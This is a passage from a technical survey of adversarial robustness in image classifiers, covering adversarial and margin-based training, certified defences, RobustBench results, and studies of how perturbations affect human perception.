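The attack in the second step has to be strong, because a network trained against a one-step attack can lower its loss by making its gradient misleading, as the ImageNet model that Tramèr's group studied did. Stronger attacks take longer to compute. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

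For the linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the inner problem of this training has an exact solution, because the worst perturbation lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁. With a score of 0.6, a ‖w‖₁ of 30.72 and a budget of 8/255, the worst-case score is 0.6 − 0.96 = −0.36, so the input is misclassified. Multiplying all the weights by 100, roughly what distillation did to the logits, also multiplies the worst-case score by 100 and increases the loss. Training can correct the worst case only by increasing the score relative to ‖w‖₁, and that ratio is the minimum perturbation.

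Suppose that 1,000 of the inputs together contribute 0.5 to the score and the other 2,072 together contribute 0.1. Setting those 2,072 weights to zero reduces the score from 0.6 to 0.5 but reduces ‖w‖₁ to 10, so the minimum perturbation rises from 0.0195 to 0.05. However, the new classifier gets some images wrong that the original got right, because the weak evidence it ignores helped the classifier as well as the attacker. For example, if the 1,000 inputs contribute −0.05 and the rest contribute 0.1, the original classifier is right and the new one is wrong.

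### Signs that the increase is real

For each model on its CIFAR-10 leaderboard, RobustBench lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy under any known attack. In April 2026, the two figures differed by more than 0.13 percentage points for only five of the 98 defended models, and all five have some unusual component besides an adversarially trained network. The gaps are small partly because few researchers design a special attack for a model that only uses standard adversarial training. But researchers have attacked the network from Mądry's group since 2017, and its lowest known accuracy is still the 44.04% that AutoAttack found in 2020, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network.

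Components that other researchers have added to these networks make a revealing comparison. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and another method adds a block based on differential equations (a neural ODE). The last row but one comes from RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, and all four rows use a budget of 8/255:

| Addition | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
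|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on an older CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, on a CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE, on a CIFAR-10 model | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In every case, the addition seemed to help under AutoAttack, but a better attack then reduced the model's robustness below that of the network it was built on. The better attack was PGD with BPDA for MeanSparse, and for the neural ODE it included perturbations transferred from the original network. The remaining robustness came from adversarial training.

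### Maximising the margin directly

Adversarial training uses one budget for every image, although some images are naturally closer to the boundary than others. Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, the method of Ding and colleagues, instead tries to increase each image's own minimum perturbation, d(x). It minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − d(xᵢ)) + β · Σ L(xⱼ, yⱼ)

The first sum runs over the images the network classifies correctly and the second over those it gets wrong, with the constant β balancing the two. If d_max is 0.1, an image with a margin of 0.03 adds 0.07 to the first sum, and an image with a margin of 0.15 adds nothing. This hinge objective therefore directs training towards images with small margins. Misclassified images have no margin to enlarge, so the second sum just trains the network to classify them correctly.

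There is no simple formula for how d(x) changes with the weights, because d(x) is the result of a search. Ding's group proved that the defender can increase d(x) without one. Let δ* be the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary. At x + δ*, the correct class and a wrong class are tied. A small adjustment to the weights that lowers the loss there gives the correct class the higher score, so the boundary no longer passes through that point. All the points closer to x were already on the correct side. If no other perturbation of the same length reached the boundary and the adjustment is small enough, the nearest point on the boundary must now be further from x.

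In the two-input model, the lead of the correct class is g = 1.2 + 0.2a − b − ab, and the smallest L∞ perturbation that reaches the boundary is about 0.766. Suppose one training step raises the constant from 1.2 to 1.3. The lead at the old boundary point rises from 0 to 0.1, and the smallest perturbation grows to about 0.808.

Lowering the loss at some other distance is not guaranteed to enlarge the margin. Suppose an image has a margin of 0.02 and the training budget is 0.03. The network misclassifies the worst point at 0.03, and training reduces the loss there, but the boundary can stay at 0.02 or even move in to 0.015. Ding and colleagues show that training with a budget below the margin raises a lower bound on the margin, whereas a budget above it raises only an upper bound. This may explain why fixed-budget training left more than a third of the training images in their L2 experiment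 with margins close to zero.

The same analysis predicts trouble with large budgets, and the experiments confirm this. A CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 24/255 from the start reached 10.90% accuracy on unaltered images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. When Ding's group raised the budget gradually from zero over the first 50 passes through the training set, the network reached 58.36% on unaltered images and 41.13% under attack at 8/255.

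### Finding the shortest perturbation, approximately

MMA training needs δ* for every correctly classified image in every batch, and computing it exactly is infeasible. Ding and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Run PGD on the image, with the length found for it last time as the budget.
2. Draw a straight line from the original image through the result.
3. Use bisection along this line to find where the correct class and a wrong class tie. If PGD succeeded, the tie lies between the original and the result. If PGD failed, search further out.
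4. Train on the image at that point if its distance is below d_max, and store the distance for next time.

PGD's solution for the two-input model was (0.5, 1). The line from the origin to this point crosses the boundary at about (0.446, 0.892). The L2 distance from the origin to this crossing is 0.997, almost exactly the minimum. The L∞ distance is 0.892, about 16% more than the minimum of 0.766, because the shortest L∞ perturbation points in a different direction. In the L∞ case, training therefore lowers the loss at a point that is not the closest one on the boundary.

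Training can also make δ* harder to find. With the margin objective alone, the loss around each image became too flat for PGD to find it easily. Ding's group fixed this by giving a third of the weight to the loss on unaltered images, which made the loss steeper again.

### MMA training under AutoAttack

Ding and colleagues tested their models more thoroughly than most defenders of the time. For each CIFAR-10 image, they tried ten runs of PGD on the model itself and 310 perturbations computed on other models. They also ran a gradient-free attack on 100 images and found nothing that PGD had missed. Their model with d_max = 32/255 kept 47.18% accuracy at 8/255.

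AutoAttack reduced this to 41.44%. The margins are therefore mostly real, but about an eighth of the reported robust accuracy was due to attacks that were too weak. A rival method, TRADES, held up better. It trains a network to be accurate on clean images and, as a separate goal, to give similar outputs for all perturbations within the budget. Ding's group measured 52.92% for TRADES, and RobustBench lists 53.08% under AutoAttack at a slightly smaller budget. The gap between the two methods doubled from 5.7 points to 11.6 under AutoAttack.

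A comparison from 2025, *Does simple trump complex?*, shows how far a margin method can mislead its designer. The simple method in it estimates the margin with the formula for a linear classifier, dividing the lead of the correct class by the size of the gradient of that lead. The complex one, called DyART, searches for an actual point on the boundary, penalises small margins exponentially, and calculates more accurately how the margin depends on the weights. The researchers added parts of DyART to the simple method one at a time, using a network called VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The table shows the version of each that did best against APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD, with cross-entropy loss:

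| Training | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin method | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With ordinary training first | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With exponential penalty as well | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Simple method with boundary search | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The paper concludes that a period of ordinary training and a heavier penalty on small margins both increase robustness. Results from AutoAttack do not support this for the simple method. Its best version looked much better than DyART under a single attack, but it had almost no robustness under the four attacks that make up AutoAttack.

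The simple method's robustness may have failed to hold up because, to save computation, its training treats the denominator of the margin formula as a constant. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the margin stays the same, but a training step that treats the denominator as constant accounts only for the increase in the numerator. The network can therefore learn large logits instead of large margins, and large logits make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, as they did with distillation. AutoAttack includes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. DyART accounts for how the whole fraction depends on the weights, and the researchers suspect that this is why its robustness held up.

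### A certificate from a Lipschitz bound

A certificate holds against every attack, including future ones. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, the guaranteed L2 distance is the gap between its two highest logits divided by √2 · L. Suppose a network has L = 1 and gives a photograph logits of 2.0 for cat and 1.4 for dog, with the rest lower. The label is then safe against every perturbation of L2 size below 0.6 / 1.414 ≈ 0.42. If the defender can prove only that each of ten layers at most doubles the distance between two inputs, the bound on L is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the same gap guarantees a distance of only about 0.0004.

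The size of a guarantee also depends on the norm. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 55.4ε, so an L2 guarantee of 0.42 covers L∞ perturbations only up to just under 2/255.

A small L prevents the network's scores from changing quickly anywhere, including between similar images of different classes. Ding and colleagues observed that a Lipschitz constraint on the whole network is often so strict that it harms accuracy. A certified model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard illustrates how much accuracy can be lost in exchange for a guarantee. It dates from 2020 and is the only one of the 98 models that RobustBench describes as verifiably robust. At 8/255, its provable robust accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. The other models on the list have no such lower limit.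 But this one classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, about half as many as the network from Mądry's group.

### A certificate from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without any analysis of the network's layers. The defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies them all, and outputs the most common label. If the top label has probability p₁ under this noise and the runner-up has probability p₂, no perturbation with an L2 size below

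R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the majority label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28.

The formula assumes the arrangement of the classes that is worst for the defender. Moving the image moves its whole cloud of noisy copies, and the vote changes fastest when a flat boundary at right angles to the movement separates the two labels. When 90% of the cloud is on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre, and the image has to move that far before the vote is tied. With σ = 0.25, R is 0.32.

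The guarantee applies only to the majority vote. The underlying network may still be easy to fool on a single copy. The guarantee is also statistical, because the defender estimates p₁ from a sample. If all 1,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% sure that p₁ is at least 0.993, which limits the radius to about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies the limit rises to about 3.8σ, but each prediction takes 100,000 passes through the network.

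More noise increases the radius for a given level of agreement, but it also destroys detail in the picture, so the network makes more mistakes and its predictions on the noisy copies agree less often. Covering every L∞ perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would take an L2 radius of 1.74. Even if 99% of the noisy copies got the right label and the other 1% all got the same wrong one, σ would have to be 0.75, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Few photographs are recognisable under that much noise. Smoothing is therefore more practical for small L2 budgets than for the usual L∞ one.

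### The best results so far

Most of the progress since 2017 has come from making adversarial training bigger. These are the leading CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, with the network from Mądry's group for comparison:

| Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry's group, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson's group, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu's group, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Wang, 2026 | 91.9% | 76.4% |

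Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained their best network with 300 million synthetic images. They measured how robust accuracy grows with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. From these trends, they predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, and that getting close to that by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation. They then showed people the perturbed images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer clearly showed the original class. CIFAR-10 images are so small that a change of 8/255 can sometimes affect how people classify them. The human study was small, so its estimate is rough.

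In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues obtained 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack by switching to a vision transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to one another, and training it for much longer. For a smaller version, adding nine synthetic images to the training data for every original CIFAR-10 image raised accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from 56.85% to 73.77%.

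The 76.4% figure is less certain. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the last layer of the model from Bartoldson's group with one that compares an image's features with typical features for each class. Part of that comparison depends on the old layer's labels for the other images in the batch, which makes the gradient unreliable, as Wang acknowledges. Wang therefore tested the model on a quarter of the test images, using Square Attack and gradient attacks on two stand-in models. The unmodified network scored 74.1% in this test, so the new layer added 2.3 points. MeanSparse had seemed to add 1.6 points to the same network until someone attacked it with BPDA. Until other researchers design attacks for Wang's layer, about 75% is a safer figure for the state of the art.

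On ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, 4/255. The highest accuracy under AutoAttack is 71.0%, reported by Wang and Li's group in 2024. Their network has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To limit the computation, they used shrunken images and a single attack step for most of the training, then full-size images and three steps for a short final stage. In a smaller network trained the same way, the final stage raised accuracy under PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%.

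*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed RobustBench's own ImageNet list in July 2026, when the list did not include this model. The top entry scored 62.12%, but it uses MeanSparse, so an attack with BPDA might lower that figure too. Bunzel also found that the newest model on any of the leaderboards dated from 2024.

### The cost on ordinary images

Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with undefended ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust models averaged 87.49% accuracy on clean images, while the best undefended model reached 99.50%. Part of that gap comes from the undefended model's better design. Compared with undefended models of the same or a similar design, the robust models lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Most of the CIFAR-100 comparisons used a similar design, and the ten that used the same design showed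 a loss of 14.0 points.

The loss of accuracy is smaller for the best recent models. The CIFAR-10 network from Bartoldson's group misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images and the one from Wu's group 4.2%, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. For users who face no attacker, the defence only adds errors. At these error rates, a test set attack, which uses only unaltered images, would take about 16 attempts against the first network, 24 against the second and 200 against the undefended one.

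### Larger budgets and other norms

A robust accuracy of 74% at 8/255 applies only to that budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), adversarial training with PGD gave a small CIFAR-10 network 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, which is barely better than guessing. Choosing the budget for each image does not prevent this. The MMA model that Ding's group had trained with d_max set to 32/255 kept only 0.81% accuracy at that budget. These defences move the decision boundary outwards by a few of the 255 steps, so an attacker who is allowed a few more steps can succeed as before.

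Robustness also carries over poorly from one norm to another. L∞ training at 8/255 changes each value by at most 0.031. An L2 perturbation of size 0.5 can change 50 values by 0.07 each, which is more than any value changes in that training. In the tests by Laidlaw's group, an ImageNet model trained in L∞ had almost no accuracy left under L2 attacks, a gap that perceptual adversarial training narrowed. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average worst-case gap between norms of 23.5 points for ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. Scale helps to some extent. The billion-parameter ImageNet network, trained only in L∞, beat the previous best L∞-trained models by about 14 points in L2 and 13 in L1.

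### Images that stay easy to attack

The average margin can rise a long way while some images remain almost undefended. The DyART paper calls one cause conflicting dynamics. All images share the same weights, so a step that moves the boundary away from one image can move it closer to another. MMA training and DyART both concentrate on small margins for this reason, but in Ding's experiment a fifth of the training images still had margins close to zero.

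How much the defence helps therefore depends on whether the attacker can choose the image. An attacker limited to 8/255 who must use one particular image will probably fail against the 73.71% model, but would almost certainly succeed against an undefended network. An attacker who can use any image needs about four attempts on average. With white-box access, they can make those attempts in private and submit only the one that works.

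## Can a model require too large a perturbation?

A model that gives every image the same label is useless, but no perturbation can change its output. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10 by raising the weight that TRADES puts on smoothness to 10,000. It labelled every image a ship. A tenth of the test images show ships, and no perturbation can make the model misclassify them. The minimum perturbation for these images is therefore infinite, which makes the average over the test set infinite too.

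### Two images share the distance between them

Suppose that two images of different true classes lie a distance D apart, and that a model classifies both correctly. Somewhere on the straight line from x₁ to x₂, at a distance a from x₁, the model stops giving the label of x₁. The minimum perturbation of x₁ is therefore at most a. Just before that point the model still gives the label of x₁, which is wrong for x₂, so the minimum perturbation of x₂ is at most D − a. Together:

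d(x₁) + d(x₂) ≤ a + (D − a) = D

If D is 1, the margins can be 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.8 and 0.2, but they cannot both be 0.8.

A model's decision boundary should be where the true class changes. Suppose each input is a single number and the true class changes at 0.5. A model whose output stays constant from 0 to 0.8 is wrong on everything between 0.5 and 0.8. An evaluation that perturbs the input 0 by up to 0.7 would still count this model as robust, because such evaluations treat the original label as correct for every perturbation within the budget. A model with its boundary at exactly 0.5 makes no mistakes but fails the same evaluation.

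*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines this limit for each image as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people assign it to another class. A perturbation budget above that size rewards the model for keeping the original label on images that people now assign to another class.

Staying below the limit does not solve everything, because norms match human judgement poorly. In one of the group's examples, a perturbation with an L2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A model that keeps its label for every perturbation of size 19 would still label the pineapple a goldfinch. A defence with a smaller budget does not cover larger changes, such as the noise, that make no difference to people. Avoiding this problem would require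 a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. Constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify any image by finding the nearest labelled example.

### Changing the image without changing the answer

An invariance-based adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed enough for people to see another class, while the model's answer stays the same. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) similarly divides the images within a perturbation budget by whether their human label changes, without reference to any model.

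*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple case. An MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, with a threshold at 0.5, resists most L∞ perturbations smaller than 0.5. An attacker can add the missing strokes of a 4 to a 1 in a grey just under the threshold. People then see a 4, but thresholding removes the added strokes, so the network still receives the original 1.

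Their general attack on MNIST uses no gradient and no model. To change as few pixels as possible, it works as follows:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training digits of all other classes by amounts that should not change what they show.
3. Find the altered digit that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, for example a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
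5. Apply different combinations of clusters to the 8, and let a generative model pick the most convincing result.

The last two steps remove changes that do not help turn the 8 into a 3, and halve the perturbation on average. Successful attacks changed a mean of 25.9 of the 784 pixels. In the study by Papernot's group, people could still read most digits with 112 pixels changed in an attempt to fool a network, far more than these attacks changed.

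The L∞ version moves each pixel value towards a digit of another class by at most ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them untouched. The table gives the share of altered images that people assigned to a new class:

| Attack | New class |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, automated | 21% |
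| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The stated rule required at least 70% of people to agree on the new label. The 2019 paper reports only 48 and 14 such images out of 100 for the first two attacks, so the table probably counts the most common answer instead.

The clearest result concerns a network that Zhang and other researchers certified in 2019. They proved that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images for every L∞ perturbation up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the automated examples at 0.4 and 12% of the handmade ones. People judged that the class had changed in 37% and 88% of them, respectively, which matches the network's rates of disagreement and suggests that it missed almost all of the changes. The proof is correct, but it guarantees a constant label even when the perturbation changes the true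 class.

Models without a certificate did badly too. On images whose human label changed within a perturbation budget of 0.4, Binary-ABS agreed with people 8% of the time, although its designers had reported 60% robust accuracy at that budget. An undefended network agreed 51% of the time.

But that comparison depends on the undefended network. In the 2019 paper, such a network agreed with people on none of the L∞ examples at 0.3, no better than the robust models, whereas in the 2020 paper it agreed on 33%. A more convincing test varies only the training budget. When Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4, the networks agreed with people less often on these images as the budget rose.

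### Why ordinary tests miss the problem

A model can respond too little to changes in its input and still score well on ordinary test images. Tramèr's group illustrate this with an artificial task, slightly simplified here. One input value is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign defines the true class. A second value is 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the class in general, but in the cleaned-up data its sign nearly always matches the class. A classifier that uses only the second value is accurate on this data and withstands changes of up to 0.99. An attacker who changes the first value by slightly more than 0.5 can therefore change the true class, but the classifier's answer stays the same.

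MNIST seems to contain such clues. The number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 within MNIST, even after perturbations of 0.4, though it is a poor sign of one in handwriting generally. When the researchers also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks agreed with people more often, but they still did worse than an undefended network when the budget was large.

A classifier can also be too sensitive to changes in one class and not sensitive enough to changes in another. Jacobsen's group built one that separates points on two spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is almost 100% accurate on ordinary test points, but an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier still labels it "inner". The classifier is too sensitive on the outer sphere, where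 an attacker can change a point's label without moving it off the sphere.

Photographs are less affected so far, because hardly any model resists perturbations large enough to change what they show. Tramèr's group chose MNIST for that reason. They cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and they warn that 32/255 may already be too large a target for CIFAR-10 defences. At the usual 8/255, the scaling study by Bartoldson's group found that only some images had become unclear to people as to their class.

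### Deflecting the attacker

If a model's boundary were in the right place, fooling it would take a change that also alters what people see. Deflection, the method of Qin and colleagues, tries to bring this about with a capsule network. Each class has a capsule, a small group of neurons whose combined activity encodes whether the class is present and what it looks like. A second network redraws the image from the winning capsule, and three detectors examine the result:

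- One rejects the input if the redrawn image is too far from it.
- Another rejects it if the capsule of a different class gives a closer copy.
- The last one rejects it if the classifier gives the redrawn image a different label.

An attacker who wants a 0 to pass as an 8 needs an image that the network can redraw well as an 8. The easiest way to get one may be to draw something like an 8. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst et al., 2019), an earlier paper that used only the first detector, found that some perturbations made the image look more like the target class.

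Qin's group designed an adaptive attack that alternates between fooling the classifier and evading the detectors. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the attack's white-box success rate was 69.0% at 16/255, compared with 96.0% for PGD, which ignores the detectors. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 28.9% of the adaptive attacks fooled the classifier and went undetected when the detectors rejected 5% of clean images. Two earlier detectors missed about 98% of such attacks.

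The group then showed 1,500 house-number images to people online, and five people named the digit in each. Counting only unanimous answers, people gave the attacker's target digit for 69.7% of the successful, undetected black-box attacks, compared with 14.3% for attacks on an ordinary convolutional network. Deflection was less common for white-box attacks, and on CIFAR-10 the altered images did not reliably resemble the target class.

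*Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) later presented a better attack on this kind of network. Capsules in an early layer vote for the classes, and a routing procedure reweights the votes over several rounds. Gu's group suspected that routing obscures the gradient, so they left it out and took the gradient of the average vote. This reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 capsule network under PGD from 17.3% to 4.83%. They also attacked the single detector from 2019 on small pictures of clothing, where the share of attacks that fooled the network undetected rose from 78.2% to 86.1%.

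They did not attack the full deflection model, so its results still depend on its designers' own attack. Its house-number network uses only one round of routing, so an attacker may gain less by leaving routing out. But the designers chose one of the weakest settings for their claim about people, because attackers with full access to the model produced fewer images that people read as the target.

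### What makes a perturbation recognisable

Adversarially trained networks often give recognisable perturbations without any detector. Helland and VanHoudnos trace this to two effects of the training. Within a small budget the loss is almost linear, so the worst L∞ perturbation raises it by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Adversarial training therefore roughly minimises

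L(x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁

The first term orients the decision boundary to separate the classes, and the second smooths the loss so that it rises slowly around each image. Their explanation is that orientation points the gradient towards typical images of a class, and smoothness keeps an iterative attack from getting stuck on the way there.

To test this, they trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, then perturbed random noise towards each class for 2,048 steps, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. With ordinary training, the result was mostly noise. A direct penalty on the gradient produced recognisable parts, such as tyres and antlers, and adversarial training produced some striking deer, dogs and trucks. The network that classified every image as a ship produced nothing recognisable, because it was smooth but had no useful decision boundary.

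The researchers judged these pictures by eye and did not test how other viewers saw them. More robust networks did not always give more recognisable pictures. TRADES at its normal setting gave the most robust network, but its pictures were less recognisable than those from two other kinds of adversarial training. Defensive distillation gave more recognisable pictures than ordinary training did.

### Perturbations that change human judgement

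Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations computed on networks can mislead people. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once and imitated the way the eye blurs the periphery of a scene. The perturbations had an L∞ size of 32/255, large enough to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, then flashes of random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

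Any strong perturbation makes a picture harder to see, so the researchers also showed each picture with its perturbation turned upside down. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. This was true of 22 of 35 participants for pets and 23 of 32 for vegetables. In another test, the picture belonged to neither of the two classes people could choose from, and they chose the attacker's target class more often than chance.

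With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original class. Elsayed's group therefore conclude that they had fooled their participants without changing the true class. A person's answer after a glimpse is not always the right standard for judging a model.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect when they computed the perturbations with adversarially trained networks. They allowed an L2 size of 30 on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, which is about 20/255 per value if spread evenly. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and picked one of nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer matched the original class. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

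When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, did not have this effect. Showing the pictures for 100 or 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste is less likely to explain the result. However, participants had to choose one of nine animals and could not say that a picture showed, for example, an altered dog.

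This gives a rough limit on useful margins for photographs. Typical ImageNet images lie about 130 apart in L2, which leaves room for a margin of 65 around each. But if people's judgement often changes within 30, a model whose label stayed the same out to 65 would often disagree with them. The limit may be lower still, because Gaziv and colleagues could find only changes that their networks identified, and may have missed smaller ones.

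### Whether the model has made a mistake

If people agree with the model's new label, counting the attack as a success understates the model's accuracy. Having people label the successful examples, with enough time to look, would correct this. In the house-number study, most black-box attacks that got past the detectors would then no longer count as model errors, but about 30% still would, because people did not vote unanimously for the target label.

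A model can yield meaningful perturbations and still be fooled by smaller ones. Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b. The true class depends only on a and changes when a rises by 0.5. The model's answer changes when a rises by 0.5, but also when b rises by 0.05. A rounding step hides the slope in b, so PGD can only change a. It finds a perturbation of 0.5, which people accept as a real change of class, although the minimum perturbation is 0.05. Similarly, *Ensemble everything everywhere* produced meaningful perturbations and still failed at 8/255.

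Even perturbations of undefended networks can contain meaningful shapes. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged the perturbations from 270 networks for the same photograph. A perturbation from one network looks like noise, but people shown the averages could pick the object from 20 choices 80.7% of the time. In these untargeted attacks, the shape was usually the original object with its contrast reversed, so adding it made the object fainter. At an L∞ size of only 0.02, about 5/255, the averaged perturbations reduced the accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%.

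People therefore need to be shown the smallest perturbation a strong adaptive attack can find, not just whichever one an attack happens to find. If they still see the original class in the perturbed input, the model has made a mistake, even if its larger perturbations look meaningful.
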